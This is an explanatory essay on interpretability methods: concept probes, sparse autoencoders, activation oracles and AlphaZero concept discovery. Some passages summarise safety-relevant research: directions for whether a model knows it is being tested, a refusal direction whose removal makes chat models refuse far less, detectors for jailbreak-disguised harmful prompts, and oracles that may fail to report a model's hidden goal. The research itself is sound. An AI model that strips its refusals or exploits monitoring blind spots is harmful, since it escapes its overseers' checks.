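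When the researchers tested both kinds of probe on real examples, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and those trained without examples of the concept averaged 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The mean cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

The design guarantees some of this similarity, because the ordinary probe selected the other probe's examples. Some mistakes may also have looked like the concept itself, as a van looks like a car. So the experiment can't show how much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from confounds, but it does show that 74% accuracy is weak evidence that a probe has found the right concept.

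Images synthesized to match the vector for "car" contained road and vegetation, which suggests some of the confounds. The probe for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the photograph, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes with the outlines of the labelled objects, the vector for "car" depended more on shiny metal and less on the road.

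The images used to represent a concept's absence also matter. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained vectors for medical concepts in a network that detects melanoma, a type of skin cancer. The probes for these concepts reached only 50 to 65% accuracy when the negative examples were random skin images, but 60 to 75% when they were images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept.

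But the vectors' meaning changed as their accuracy improved. The vector for "regular vascular structures" was now more similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other, although the two concepts are opposites. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this was because the two concepts shared the same negative examples. Both probes could succeed by detecting the presence of vascular structures, without distinguishing regular from irregular ones. The researchers decided that neither set of medical vectors could support conclusions about the network.

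Standard checks for misleading probes target different faults. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks for probes on language models. Noël (2026) explains in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* that investigators train a probe on the real labels and on random ones, then subtract the second accuracy from the first. If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones, it is probably flexible enough to learn almost anything, so its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the network. A score of 55% on random labels would make the 95% stronger evidence.

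Researchers still use this design. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), for example, pairs real probes for parts of speech with control probes. But a control task won't reveal that a probe detects roads instead of cars, because roads help predict the real labels and not the random ones.

The significance test in Kim and colleagues' TCAV has a similar gap. They typically train a vector 500 times, each time with different random images as negative examples, and reject it if the scores don't differ consistently from 0.5. This removes vectors whose scores depend on a chance selection of random images. But the concept images stay the same, so if they all contain roads, the confound can persist in every run.

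Collecting more images of the same kind doesn't help much. In experiments with eight image networks, de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025) report in *On the Performance of Concept Probing* that 250 training examples were enough for a probe to reach 97.3% of its best accuracy on average. However, they didn't measure the direction each probe learned, and a probe can reach its best accuracy by relying on a confound.

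Label errors did more harm when they were systematic. Flipping 20% of the labels at random reduced accuracy by 9.3% in relative terms. In a widely used bird photo dataset, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found that 18.2% of the labels they checked were wrong, nearly all because they marked an absent feature as present. Training on those labels reduced accuracy by 13.1%.

Even a probe that detects the right concept doesn't show that the network uses it. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson studied the chess program Stockfish. They removed positions with a certain concept, such as an advantage in bishops, from the training data and measured how much worse the resulting program played. They concluded that a linear probe's accuracy is a somewhat unreliable guide to how important a concept is. TCAV comes closer to testing use because it measures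 an effect on the output, but its result still depends on how well the vector represents the concept.

Disagreements can also come from the choice of layer rather than the probe dataset. Nicolson and colleagues found that vectors from different layers of one network can give opposite TCAV scores for the same concept, even when the probes are accurate in each layer.

### Tests on language models

For language models, investigators usually write or generate the probe stimuli instead of labelling existing ones, which gives them more control but means they must also choose the wording. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) builds datasets for concepts such as ambition, democracy and envy by rewriting sentences from a template, once with the concept and once without. In one pair, the positive sentence is about athletes who train hard because they want to excel, and the negative one is about how many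 fans came to the games. Both sentences are about sport and have similar grammar, but they differ in more than one idea. A probe trained on many such pairs could learn any difference that recurs across them.

Noël measured how wording affects a direction that is supposed to represent whether a model is being tested. Researchers typically obtain this direction by averaging a model's activations over prompts that announce a test and, separately, over prompts that look like ordinary use, then subtracting one average from the other. They use the same procedure to find directions for refusal and truthfulness.

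Noël wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, then put the same tasks in all 36 combinations. When he computed the direction twice from one combination, using different tasks, the cosine between the results was 0.9995. Between different combinations, the cosine was only 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees, so the direction depended far more on the wording around the tasks than on the tasks themselves.

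These directions agree much better than the image vectors of Ramaswamy and colleagues, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The models differ, and a difference between averages doesn't subtract distracting signals as a trained classifier does. It may therefore be less specific to a dataset, but it may also include more that is unrelated to the concept.

The wording also affected conclusions about the models. Two published studies had disagreed about whether larger models represent being tested more clearly or less clearly. Across four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, Noël found a correlation of +0.94 between model size and the direction's score with one combination and −0.82 with another, although the two combinations differed only in how they presented ordinary use. Of the 36 combinations, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one.

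Four models are very few for a correlation, so some variation would appear by chance. But each combination's trend was largely the same when Noël scored it on separate halves of the test items, and two other model families also had both positive and negative trends.

Noël then estimated how much more data would help, using a measure of how reliably the scores rank the models:

reliability = *M* / (*M* + *F*/*k* + *I*/*n* + *R*/(*kn*))

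*M* is the variance between models, *F* is the variance from models responding differently to the framings, *I* is the variance from models responding differently to the test items, and *R* is the remaining variance. The experiment uses *k* framings and *n* sets of items. With one framing and one set of items, the reliability was 0.018, compared with the conventional standard of 0.80. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, because *F* would remain, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. The exact values depend on the four Qwen2.5 models and the framings Noël wrote.

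The standard test set was also confounded, because its examples of tests were multiple-choice questions and its examples of ordinary use were real user requests. A classifier that only counted words could tell them apart almost perfectly. When Noël shuffled the labels that defined the direction, the result still reached 70 to 116% of the published scores. His conclusion is only about the measurement, and he doesn't claim that models lack a representation of being tested.

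### How much does matching the data help?

A good defence of labelled methods is that they answer a narrow question and often need only a few hundred labelled images. A probe tests whether a simple classifier can use a layer's activations to separate one given set of examples from another. The result does depend on the network. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found that probes were much less accurate for concepts irrelevant to a network's task than for relevant ones.

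Imperfect vectors can also be informative. Kim and colleagues found that TCAV linked red to fire engines and stripes to zebras, as expected. In the network that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues studied, moving along the "dog" vector raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, versus about half the time for most other classes. Their probes had therefore captured something about dogs, along with other things.

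To reduce dependence on the dataset, Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing probe images that resemble the network's training data. Investigators could reuse the training images themselves if these have suitable labels. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found no measurable loss of accuracy from doing so, but they could test this only on traffic signs and artificial pictures of trains.

The evidence that matching the probe dataset to the training data improves explanations is indirect. Ramaswamy and colleagues replaced the scene network's final layer and trained the new one to reproduce the original network's choices, using only images from a probe dataset. The new layer made the same choice for 63.7% of images with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20k, which suggests that ADE20k is closer to the training data. For a network that identifies birds, with probe images from the same collection as its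 training data, the figure was 89.3%. But the bird and scene networks perform different tasks, and the experiment didn't test whether matched images produce better labels for units or more accurate concept vectors.

Matching can also preserve the confounds in the training data. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on artificial images of coloured and textured shapes in which only triangles could be red, though not all triangles were. One of the classes it learned to recognize was striped triangles of any colour. TCAV still gave "red" a high score for this class, because the vector for "red" pointed partly towards "triangle". The network was probably not relying on colour, since it recognized all 2,374 striped triangles in its test set.

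The explanation in that experiment was misleading even though the probe images came from the same kind of data as the training images. Red squares might have separated the two concepts, but only because the training data contained none. Rust and Movshon defended the use of designed stimuli in visual neuroscience for a similar reason.

Investigators can also narrow their claims. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that an explanation should apply only to images like those in the probe dataset. "Unit 239 overlaps with labelled horses in Pascal" is correct, and the result from ADE20k doesn't contradict it. But if someone shortens it to "unit 239 detects horses" and relies on that label, they may wrongly predict what the network will do with other images.

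However, better images can't make up for a missing label. If neither dataset has a label for what unit 239 responds to, Network Dissection will still label it "horse" or "pool table". Some researchers therefore learn a dictionary of features from the activations first and look for names afterwards.

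## Do methods without labels escape the problem?

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels because it builds its dictionary from a model's activations alone. But those activations depend on the inputs researchers choose, usually hundreds of millions of words of text. Researchers also have to choose the autoencoder's design and name the features it finds.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

For each input, the encoder converts a layer's activations, the list *x*, into a much longer list of numbers, *z*₁ to *z*ₘ, most of which are zero. Each number has its own direction in activation space, *d*₁ to *d*ₘ. The decoder multiplies each direction by its number and adds up the results. Apart from a constant, this gives an approximation of the original activations:

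*x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

A latent is one of these numbers together with its direction, and the dictionary is the whole set. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 latents for a layer with 2,304 activations. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over the training text:

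loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the approximation. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, which discourages the autoencoder from using many latents at once. TopK autoencoders have no penalty and instead keep only the *k* largest latents for each input.

Suppose a layer has two units, with activations of 3 and 4. Two latents with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reproduce these activations exactly with values of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. One latent with the direction (0.6, 0.8) can also reproduce them exactly, with a value of 5 and a penalty of 5λ. If this combination of activations is common in the training text, the autoencoder will tend to learn the single latent.

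Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind this in *Position*. A large collection of text covers a huge number of concepts, but any one sentence contains only a few. The directions that let a few at a time describe each activation might therefore be the features that the model uses. The loss rewards only accurate descriptions that use few directions, so researchers have to test separately whether the model uses them.

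The latents have no names after training. To name one, researchers collect the text excerpts that activate it most strongly and look for what the excerpts have in common. There are too many latents to do this by hand, so researchers usually give a language model these excerpts, along with some that don't activate the latent, and ask it for a description. A second model then uses the description to predict which other excerpts will activate the latent, and the accuracy of its predictions is the description's score.

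### The choice of training text

Peng and colleagues give examples of how closely a dictionary's latents reflect its training text. An autoencoder trained on news headlines had latents for cats and Hollywood. One trained on speeches in the US Congress had latents for postal reform, the debt ceiling and North Dakota.

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) tested whether the training text also affects a feature that matters for safety. Chat models usually refuse harmful requests, and earlier researchers had found a "refusal direction" in activation space that helps produce this behaviour. It is the difference between a model's average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction from the activations makes the model refuse much less often.

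Two autoencoders were trained on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens (words or pieces of words). One used the Pile, a general collection of text, and the other used conversations with chatbots.

The autoencoder trained on conversations had a latent that was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. It took more than 32 latents from the autoencoder trained on the Pile to approximate the refusal direction better than this one did. The Pile latents that contributed most were harder to connect with refusal. One was active at line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

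This was hard to detect from general measures of quality. On chat text, the autoencoder trained on conversations explained 81% of the variance in the activations, and the one trained on the Pile explained 75%. An investigator who saw only these figures might have considered either autoencoder good enough.

The training text mattered more than the version of the model. The researchers trained another autoencoder on conversations, but with activations from the base model, before chat training. It reconstructed the refusal direction more closely than the autoencoder trained on the Pile with the chat model's activations.

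Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for a dictionary trained on it to learn a latent for refusal. Suppose the dictionary has room for one more latent. A latent for line breaks in chemistry text would reduce the squared error by 1 on one token in 10,000, and a latent for refusal would reduce it by 10 on one token in a million. The average reduction per token is 0.0001 for chemistry and 0.00001 for refusal, so training would favor the chemistry latent. On chat text, where refusal is relevant to one token in 1,000, the refusal latent's average reduction rises to 0.01, and training would strongly favor it instead.

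Korznikov and colleagues found a similar effect with artificial activations, which they built from 3,200 known feature directions so that they could check which ones the latents recovered. The most common feature was present in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tried explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

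Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the same three designs recovered almost nothing even when every feature was equally common, while TopK recovered 99.9%. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text.

The refusal study used one small model and only one autoencoder for each combination of training text and model, so some of the differences could be due to chance. But in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that further training on chat data also made autoencoders for a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, better at detecting harmful requests.

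Choosing better text is therefore a practical remedy when investigators know what they are looking for. Kissane and colleagues had the refusal direction to compare their latents with, and they could guess that conversations would contain more refusals. Investigators have no such comparison for a feature nobody has thought of, and they don't know which text to add. They could train a much larger dictionary on more varied text, which should leave room for rarer features, but they would still have to decide what counts as varied.

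### What the design assumes

Different autoencoders can find different features in the same activations. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) analysed this using receptive fields, an idea from neuroscience. They define a latent's receptive field as the set of all activation patterns that make it active, and examine what shape each autoencoder design allows this set to have.

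In two common autoencoder designs, ReLU and JumpReLU, a latent is active when a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold, so it responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a model represents three concepts as the values 1, 3 and 5 along a line. A latent that is active above 2 responds to the second and third concepts, and one that is active below 4 responds to the first and second. No single latent can isolate the middle concept, however much text the autoencoder is trained on.

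Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. They gave each latent an F1 score, which combines how much of its activity falls on a concept with how much of the concept it covers. A latent that responded to every example of a concept and to twice as many other inputs would score 0.5. The ReLU and JumpReLU designs scored 1 on a concept that a straight line could separate from the others, but at most 0.5 on one that no straight line could separate.

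TopK has more flexible receptive fields but uses the same number of latents, *k*, for every input. In another test, the five concepts varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of the variation within a concept only when *k* was larger than that concept's number of dimensions. TopK will therefore describe concepts with many dimensions badly if *k* is set to suit those with few.

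The team then built a design called SpaDE, which responds to how close an input is to a set of learned reference points. It scored 1 on both kinds of concept in the first test. With activations from DINOv2, an image-processing network, it had the most specific latents for all ten classes of photograph and perfect scores for four of them, including French horns and petrol pumps. But SpaDE assumes that concepts are separated by distance, and all these experiments used mutually exclusive concepts. Concepts in ordinary text often overlap, so the results don't show that SpaDE would work better on text. Hindupur and colleagues don't present it as the best design for every purpose.

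*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) points out that standard autoencoder designs assume every concept is a direction. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can represent. An autoencoder can cover the circle with a group of latents, but someone who reads the latents one at a time may never notice that they form a group. David and Gallant's V1 recordings showed a similar dependence on the choice of model.

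The result also depends on chance, because training starts from random settings determined by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, as processed by the sixth layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M.

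They paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Only 42% of the latents were shared. When they trained nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two dictionaries of 131,000 latents, trained from different seeds on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents.

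The unshared latents were harder to describe on average, but many had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865, above the average of 0.72. Its match in the other dictionary had a similarity to it of only 0.10. An investigator who trained only the other autoencoder might have concluded that the model had no such feature.

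Some of the unshared latents may divide the same information differently. If one dictionary has a single latent where the other has three at right angles to one another, each of the three could have a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with the single latent and would not count as shared. The overlap also depends on how the autoencoders are designed and trained. ReLU autoencoders shared more latents than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries had found that over 90% of latents were shared. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries.

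In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) examined how dictionary size affects what an autoencoder finds. They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of the added latents reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information that they captured. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the 768-latent dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure".

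Other latents in the larger dictionaries combined several from the smaller ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes as separate features. A small dictionary can use six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. The penalty favours the larger dictionary's solution, for the same reason that it favoured the single latent for the activations 3 and 4, even though the model represents colour and shape separately.

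To take such combinations apart, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one of the large dictionaries. It described each direction as a sum of an average of about four others. A direction for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people and Germany, and also for astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given such a breakdown, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching direction out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

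The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may contain information that its parts don't capture. Still, neither dictionary is obviously the model's real list of features. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task. This is sensible for a known task, but someone searching for unexpected features would have no clear point at which to stop.

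### Do the most active examples show what a latent means?

Even a well-chosen direction can get the wrong name if researchers look at too narrow a range of inputs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this with single neurons in BERT, an early language model. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model. For each neuron they studied, they read the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most.

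In questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to sentences that asked about the meaning of a song. In Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, the top sentences were about characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each set would have supported a confident description of the neuron, but the three descriptions have nothing obvious in common.

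Neuron 221 was not unusual, since the neurons studied had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections. Six annotators looked for patterns in the top sentences for 25 neurons and 33 random directions, and in 29 sets of random sentences. Two annotators read each set without knowing whether its sentences were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random sets.

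Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main reasons, besides the annotators' tendency to see patterns that aren't there. First, BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to come from the same neighbourhood and have something in common. Second, the four collections occupy different parts of activation space, so the furthest neighbourhood is different in each.

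Some directions did have a more stable meaning. The researchers divided each collection into five groups, from the sentences that activated a neuron least to those that activated it most, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. This was true of 23 to 30% of the pairs of neurons and words within one collection, but of only 1.9% in all four. If the order of the groups were random, fewer than one pair in ten million would show such a trend in all four, so these neurons must track something that the collections share.

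The study came before the use of sparse autoencoders on language models, and researchers hoped that latents would have clearer meanings than neurons. But they still usually name a latent from its most active examples in one collection, and often test the name on more excerpts from the same collection. A description of neuron 221 as "questions about songs" might have passed such a test if the excerpts came from Quora. Smith and colleagues note that their own scores for descriptions depended heavily on the dataset, and that weak activations, which top examples leave out, often make no sense.

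The result for random directions is also relevant to autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions in which they fixed part of the dictionary or the encoder at random values, or kept it close to them. If standard tests measure whether an autoencoder has found real features, these versions should do much worse. For a layer of Gemma 2 2B, the scores were surprisingly close:

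| Test | Trained autoencoder | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baseline in the first row is only partly random, because its directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity with their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction of length 1 could therefore have a learned part of length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. With completely fixed directions, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

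In one comparison, fixed random directions matched a trained sparse autoencoder at detecting known concepts, with both scoring 0.70. In a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents, a few will track almost any concept by chance. A plausible name and a good score are therefore weak evidence that a latent is a feature the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders themselves.

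An average score can also hide poor descriptions of the most active latents. Suppose a dictionary has 900 latents that are each active on 0.01% of tokens and score 0.9, and 100 that are each active on 20% of tokens and score 0.2. The average score is 0.83. Weighting each score by how often its latent is active lowers the average to 0.20, because the 100 poorly described latents account for almost all the activity. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting the weighted average as well.

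### Finding concepts and using them

Peng and colleagues accept much of the negative evidence but think researchers have been testing sparse autoencoders on the wrong tasks. Most of the disappointing results came from trying to detect a concept the researchers had already chosen, or to make a model express it, and simpler methods are good at this. A linear probe can use all the information in the activations, whereas a latent has only the information kept in the reconstruction.

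They point instead to tasks where the goal is to find an unknown concept, so nobody could train a probe for it beforehand. In one, researchers studied what makes people click on headlines. They selected latents that predicted clicks, had a language model describe them, and treated the descriptions as hypotheses. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model directly or counting phrases, and human raters found them more helpful.

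In another case, researchers studied how a model writes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. Changing the model's activations confirmed this. The researchers used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. Few investigators would have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" at that point in the poem.

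This use is also more tolerant of errors. If a latent leads researchers to suspect that headlines about surprise get more clicks, they can label headlines for surprise themselves and check, so it doesn't matter if the latent failed to activate on some of them. This check can rule out false hypotheses, but it can't reveal a concept that no latent in the dictionary pointed to.

Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the investigator couldn't have named it in advance as the answer to the question. Even a familiar concept such as surprise can qualify. Their argument is therefore about unlabelled concepts, and their examples don't show that autoencoders can find features alien to humans.

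Smith and colleagues provide the most detailed case against relying on these tools. They trained detectors for harmful requests, including ones disguised with "jailbreaks" (wordings meant to get around a model's refusals). They used about 4,000 prompts for training, then tested the detectors on prompts from other sources with new jailbreaks. They expected detectors based on a few latents to generalize better than linear probes, because a linear probe has more opportunity to pick up accidental differences between the training examples.

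The opposite happened. The linear probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one more than 99.9% of the time, even on the new prompts. No single latent could separate the training prompts properly. A combination of about 20 could, but it did worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team decided to deprioritize basic research on sparse autoencoders.

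Other comparisons had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that sparse autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but not consistently. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested whether models recognize that a question has an answer. Probes did better than autoencoder latents on the type of data used for training, and the latents transferred unevenly to other types.

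These results fit the distinction that Peng and colleagues draw, but the result for harmful requests also raises a problem for discovery. If no single latent corresponds to harmful intent, someone who read through the dictionary without that concept in mind might not have found it. Smith and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including that the autoencoder failed to learn the concept, or that the model doesn't represent harmful intent as one feature and the linear probe succeeded by combining many other features.

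The autoencoders' one clear success was exposing a flaw in the data. While looking through the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, the researchers noticed one for question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a detector could have done well by looking for punctuation. The researchers removed this confound before running the comparison, which helped the linear probe too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that researchers can also find such flaws with simpler methods, for instance by reading the texts that a linear probe scores highest. Autoencoders may therefore be useful for finding what nobody thought to look for, but researchers haven't shown that they are the only way to do it.

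### Models that describe activations in words

A newer approach, the activation oracle, uses no dictionary. It is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers usually start with a copy of the model they are studying. They insert activations from the original into the copy at reserved places in a prompt, add a question in ordinary language and train the copy to answer correctly. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes oracles for four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles were trained on about a million examples.

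An investigator can ask an oracle about anything, so there is no fixed label set. But the oracle can only be trained on questions with known answers. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports that a recent oracle's training was 37.5% questions about the user, 37.5% predicting the surrounding text of web pages, 20% predicting the model's response, and 5% predicting the next step of the model's reasoning.

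Most of this mixture trains the oracle to recover information about the text or its author. None of the four categories contains direct questions about a goal that the model never expresses. Such questions would be hard to write because the trainers would need to know the answers. The trainers also can't write an answer about a feature that has no name.

Oracles can sometimes go beyond their training. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of the model Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which each copy gave hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. An oracle trained only on activations from the original model, which had no secret word, named the secret word 94% of the time for one group of these copies.

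Bersia and Gaintseva then trained oracles on the copies themselves, expecting each oracle to become especially good at reading its own copy. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret word were right 71% of the time, but those trained on a copy with the same word were right only 35% of the time. A linear probe could still find the word in these oracles' activations, so the information had reached them but didn't appear in their answers.

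One possible reason is that the secret word was present throughout the oracle's training, so it never helped the oracle tell one answer from another. A property that never varies in a probe dataset causes a similar problem, because no comparison within the dataset can reveal its effect. The experiment covered only five words and one model, and the differences were smaller for copies of the model trained to refuse all questions about the word. But the results suggest that an oracle trained on a model with a constant hidden goal could become worse at reporting that goal.

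Activation oracles can also give answers too vague to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test of publicly released oracles on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers had this problem. An investigator can't treat such an answer as evidence that a feature is present or absent.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders use one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. This lets researchers check a description without writing a question and answer for every example. But the method will work least well for features that are hard to put into words.

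## Do AI models have concepts for which humans have no word?

A feature may be hard to put into words because nobody has needed a word for it yet, or because people could never understand it. Missing words are common. For example, Russian has separate terms for lighter and darker blue, while English just has "blue". Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xeno-Interpretability* that having a word for a distinction is different from being able to represent it. An English speaker can see both blues and quickly learn the Russian terms.

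These possibilities require different evidence. To show that a model has a labelled concept, investigators need to find activations that track it and evidence that the model uses them. For an unlabelled concept, someone also has to think of the name, as happened with the brain's response to food. For an alien feature that people can learn, investigators also have to show that people lacked the concept beforehand and could apply it to new cases after studying it. The case for a feature that nobody could ever learn depends largely on argument, because failed attempts to teach it can't prove that it is unlearnable.

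### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best evidence for learnable alien features comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and its search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations. AlphaZero plays better than any human, but that alone doesn't show that it has unfamiliar concepts, because it could be applying familiar ones with more calculation.

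In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for new concepts without starting from a list of names. They chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. AlphaZero had learned the concepts behind these differences late in training, so they were likely to be complex.

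In each position, the researchers compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with others that its search had rated worse. Let *z*⁺ be the network's activations at one step of the chosen continuation, and *z*⁻ its activations at the same step of a worse one. They looked for a concept vector *v* such that, at every step,

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If the plan was to avoid something, the inequality was reversed. Among the vectors that fit, the method prefers the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. (It also needs a minimum gap or length, since a vector of zeros would otherwise always win.)

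Suppose a layer has three units. Their activations are (3, 1, 2) and (4, 0, 2) at two steps of the chosen continuation, and (1, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 2) at the same steps of the worse one. The first unit alone separates the two continuations, so the vector is (1, 0, 0) or a multiple of it, and we can find it without knowing what that unit stands for.

Many candidates found this way were already familiar or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. They collected other positions that satisfied the same constraints, called prototypes, and used some of them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero. This student had to agree with AlphaZero's best move less than 20% of the time before training, and then improve on prototypes it hadn't seen. This teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

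The researchers then filtered the concepts for novelty. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and derived a set of directions from each collection of activations. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always reproduced its vector more accurately than the same number of human directions. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

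The novelty filter also depends on a probe dataset. It shows only that the sampled human games rarely put the network into certain states, so some humans may still have the concept. A grandmaster might understand an idea but avoid it because it is hard to carry out under time pressure. The two collections of games also weren't very different overall. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 dimensions and those from human games along 7,857, about 5% fewer.

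The researchers then recruited four grandmasters who had each won a world championship title. They gave each player four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, and no two players shared a concept. The players first tried the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

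| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because whole-number changes with this pattern and average must have a standard error of at least 0.3 across the concepts. The gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still reasonable evidence against chance.

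It's harder to tell what the grandmasters learned, because no comparison group studied other positions. The researchers did run this control with their AI students, and those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved less on the concept puzzles. But students trained on a concept's prototypes also did better on random positions, so the prototypes had taught them something general too. The grandmasters may likewise have learned to expect quiet, counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level are less susceptible. A second group of strong players who studied random AlphaZero positions would have shown how much this expectation affected the grandmasters' results.

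One of the puzzles illustrates these concepts. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king so much that White can sacrifice the queen a few moves later and still stand better. Without the advance, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first, and two of the four new ones after studying the concept.

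Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but combining them in positions like these was new. Schut and colleagues offer a rough description of the concept but admit that it may not be clear exactly what its puzzles have in common. That makes it a good candidate for a concept humans have no word for. It doesn't seem to be beyond human understanding, and a method that keeps only teachable concepts is unlikely to find one that humans can't understand.

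### Patterns that people can't see

An older result concerns patterns that people can't perceive. Changing a photograph of a dog too slightly for a person to notice can make a classifier call it a cat. Such images are called adversarial examples, and earlier researchers explained them as bugs in the network.

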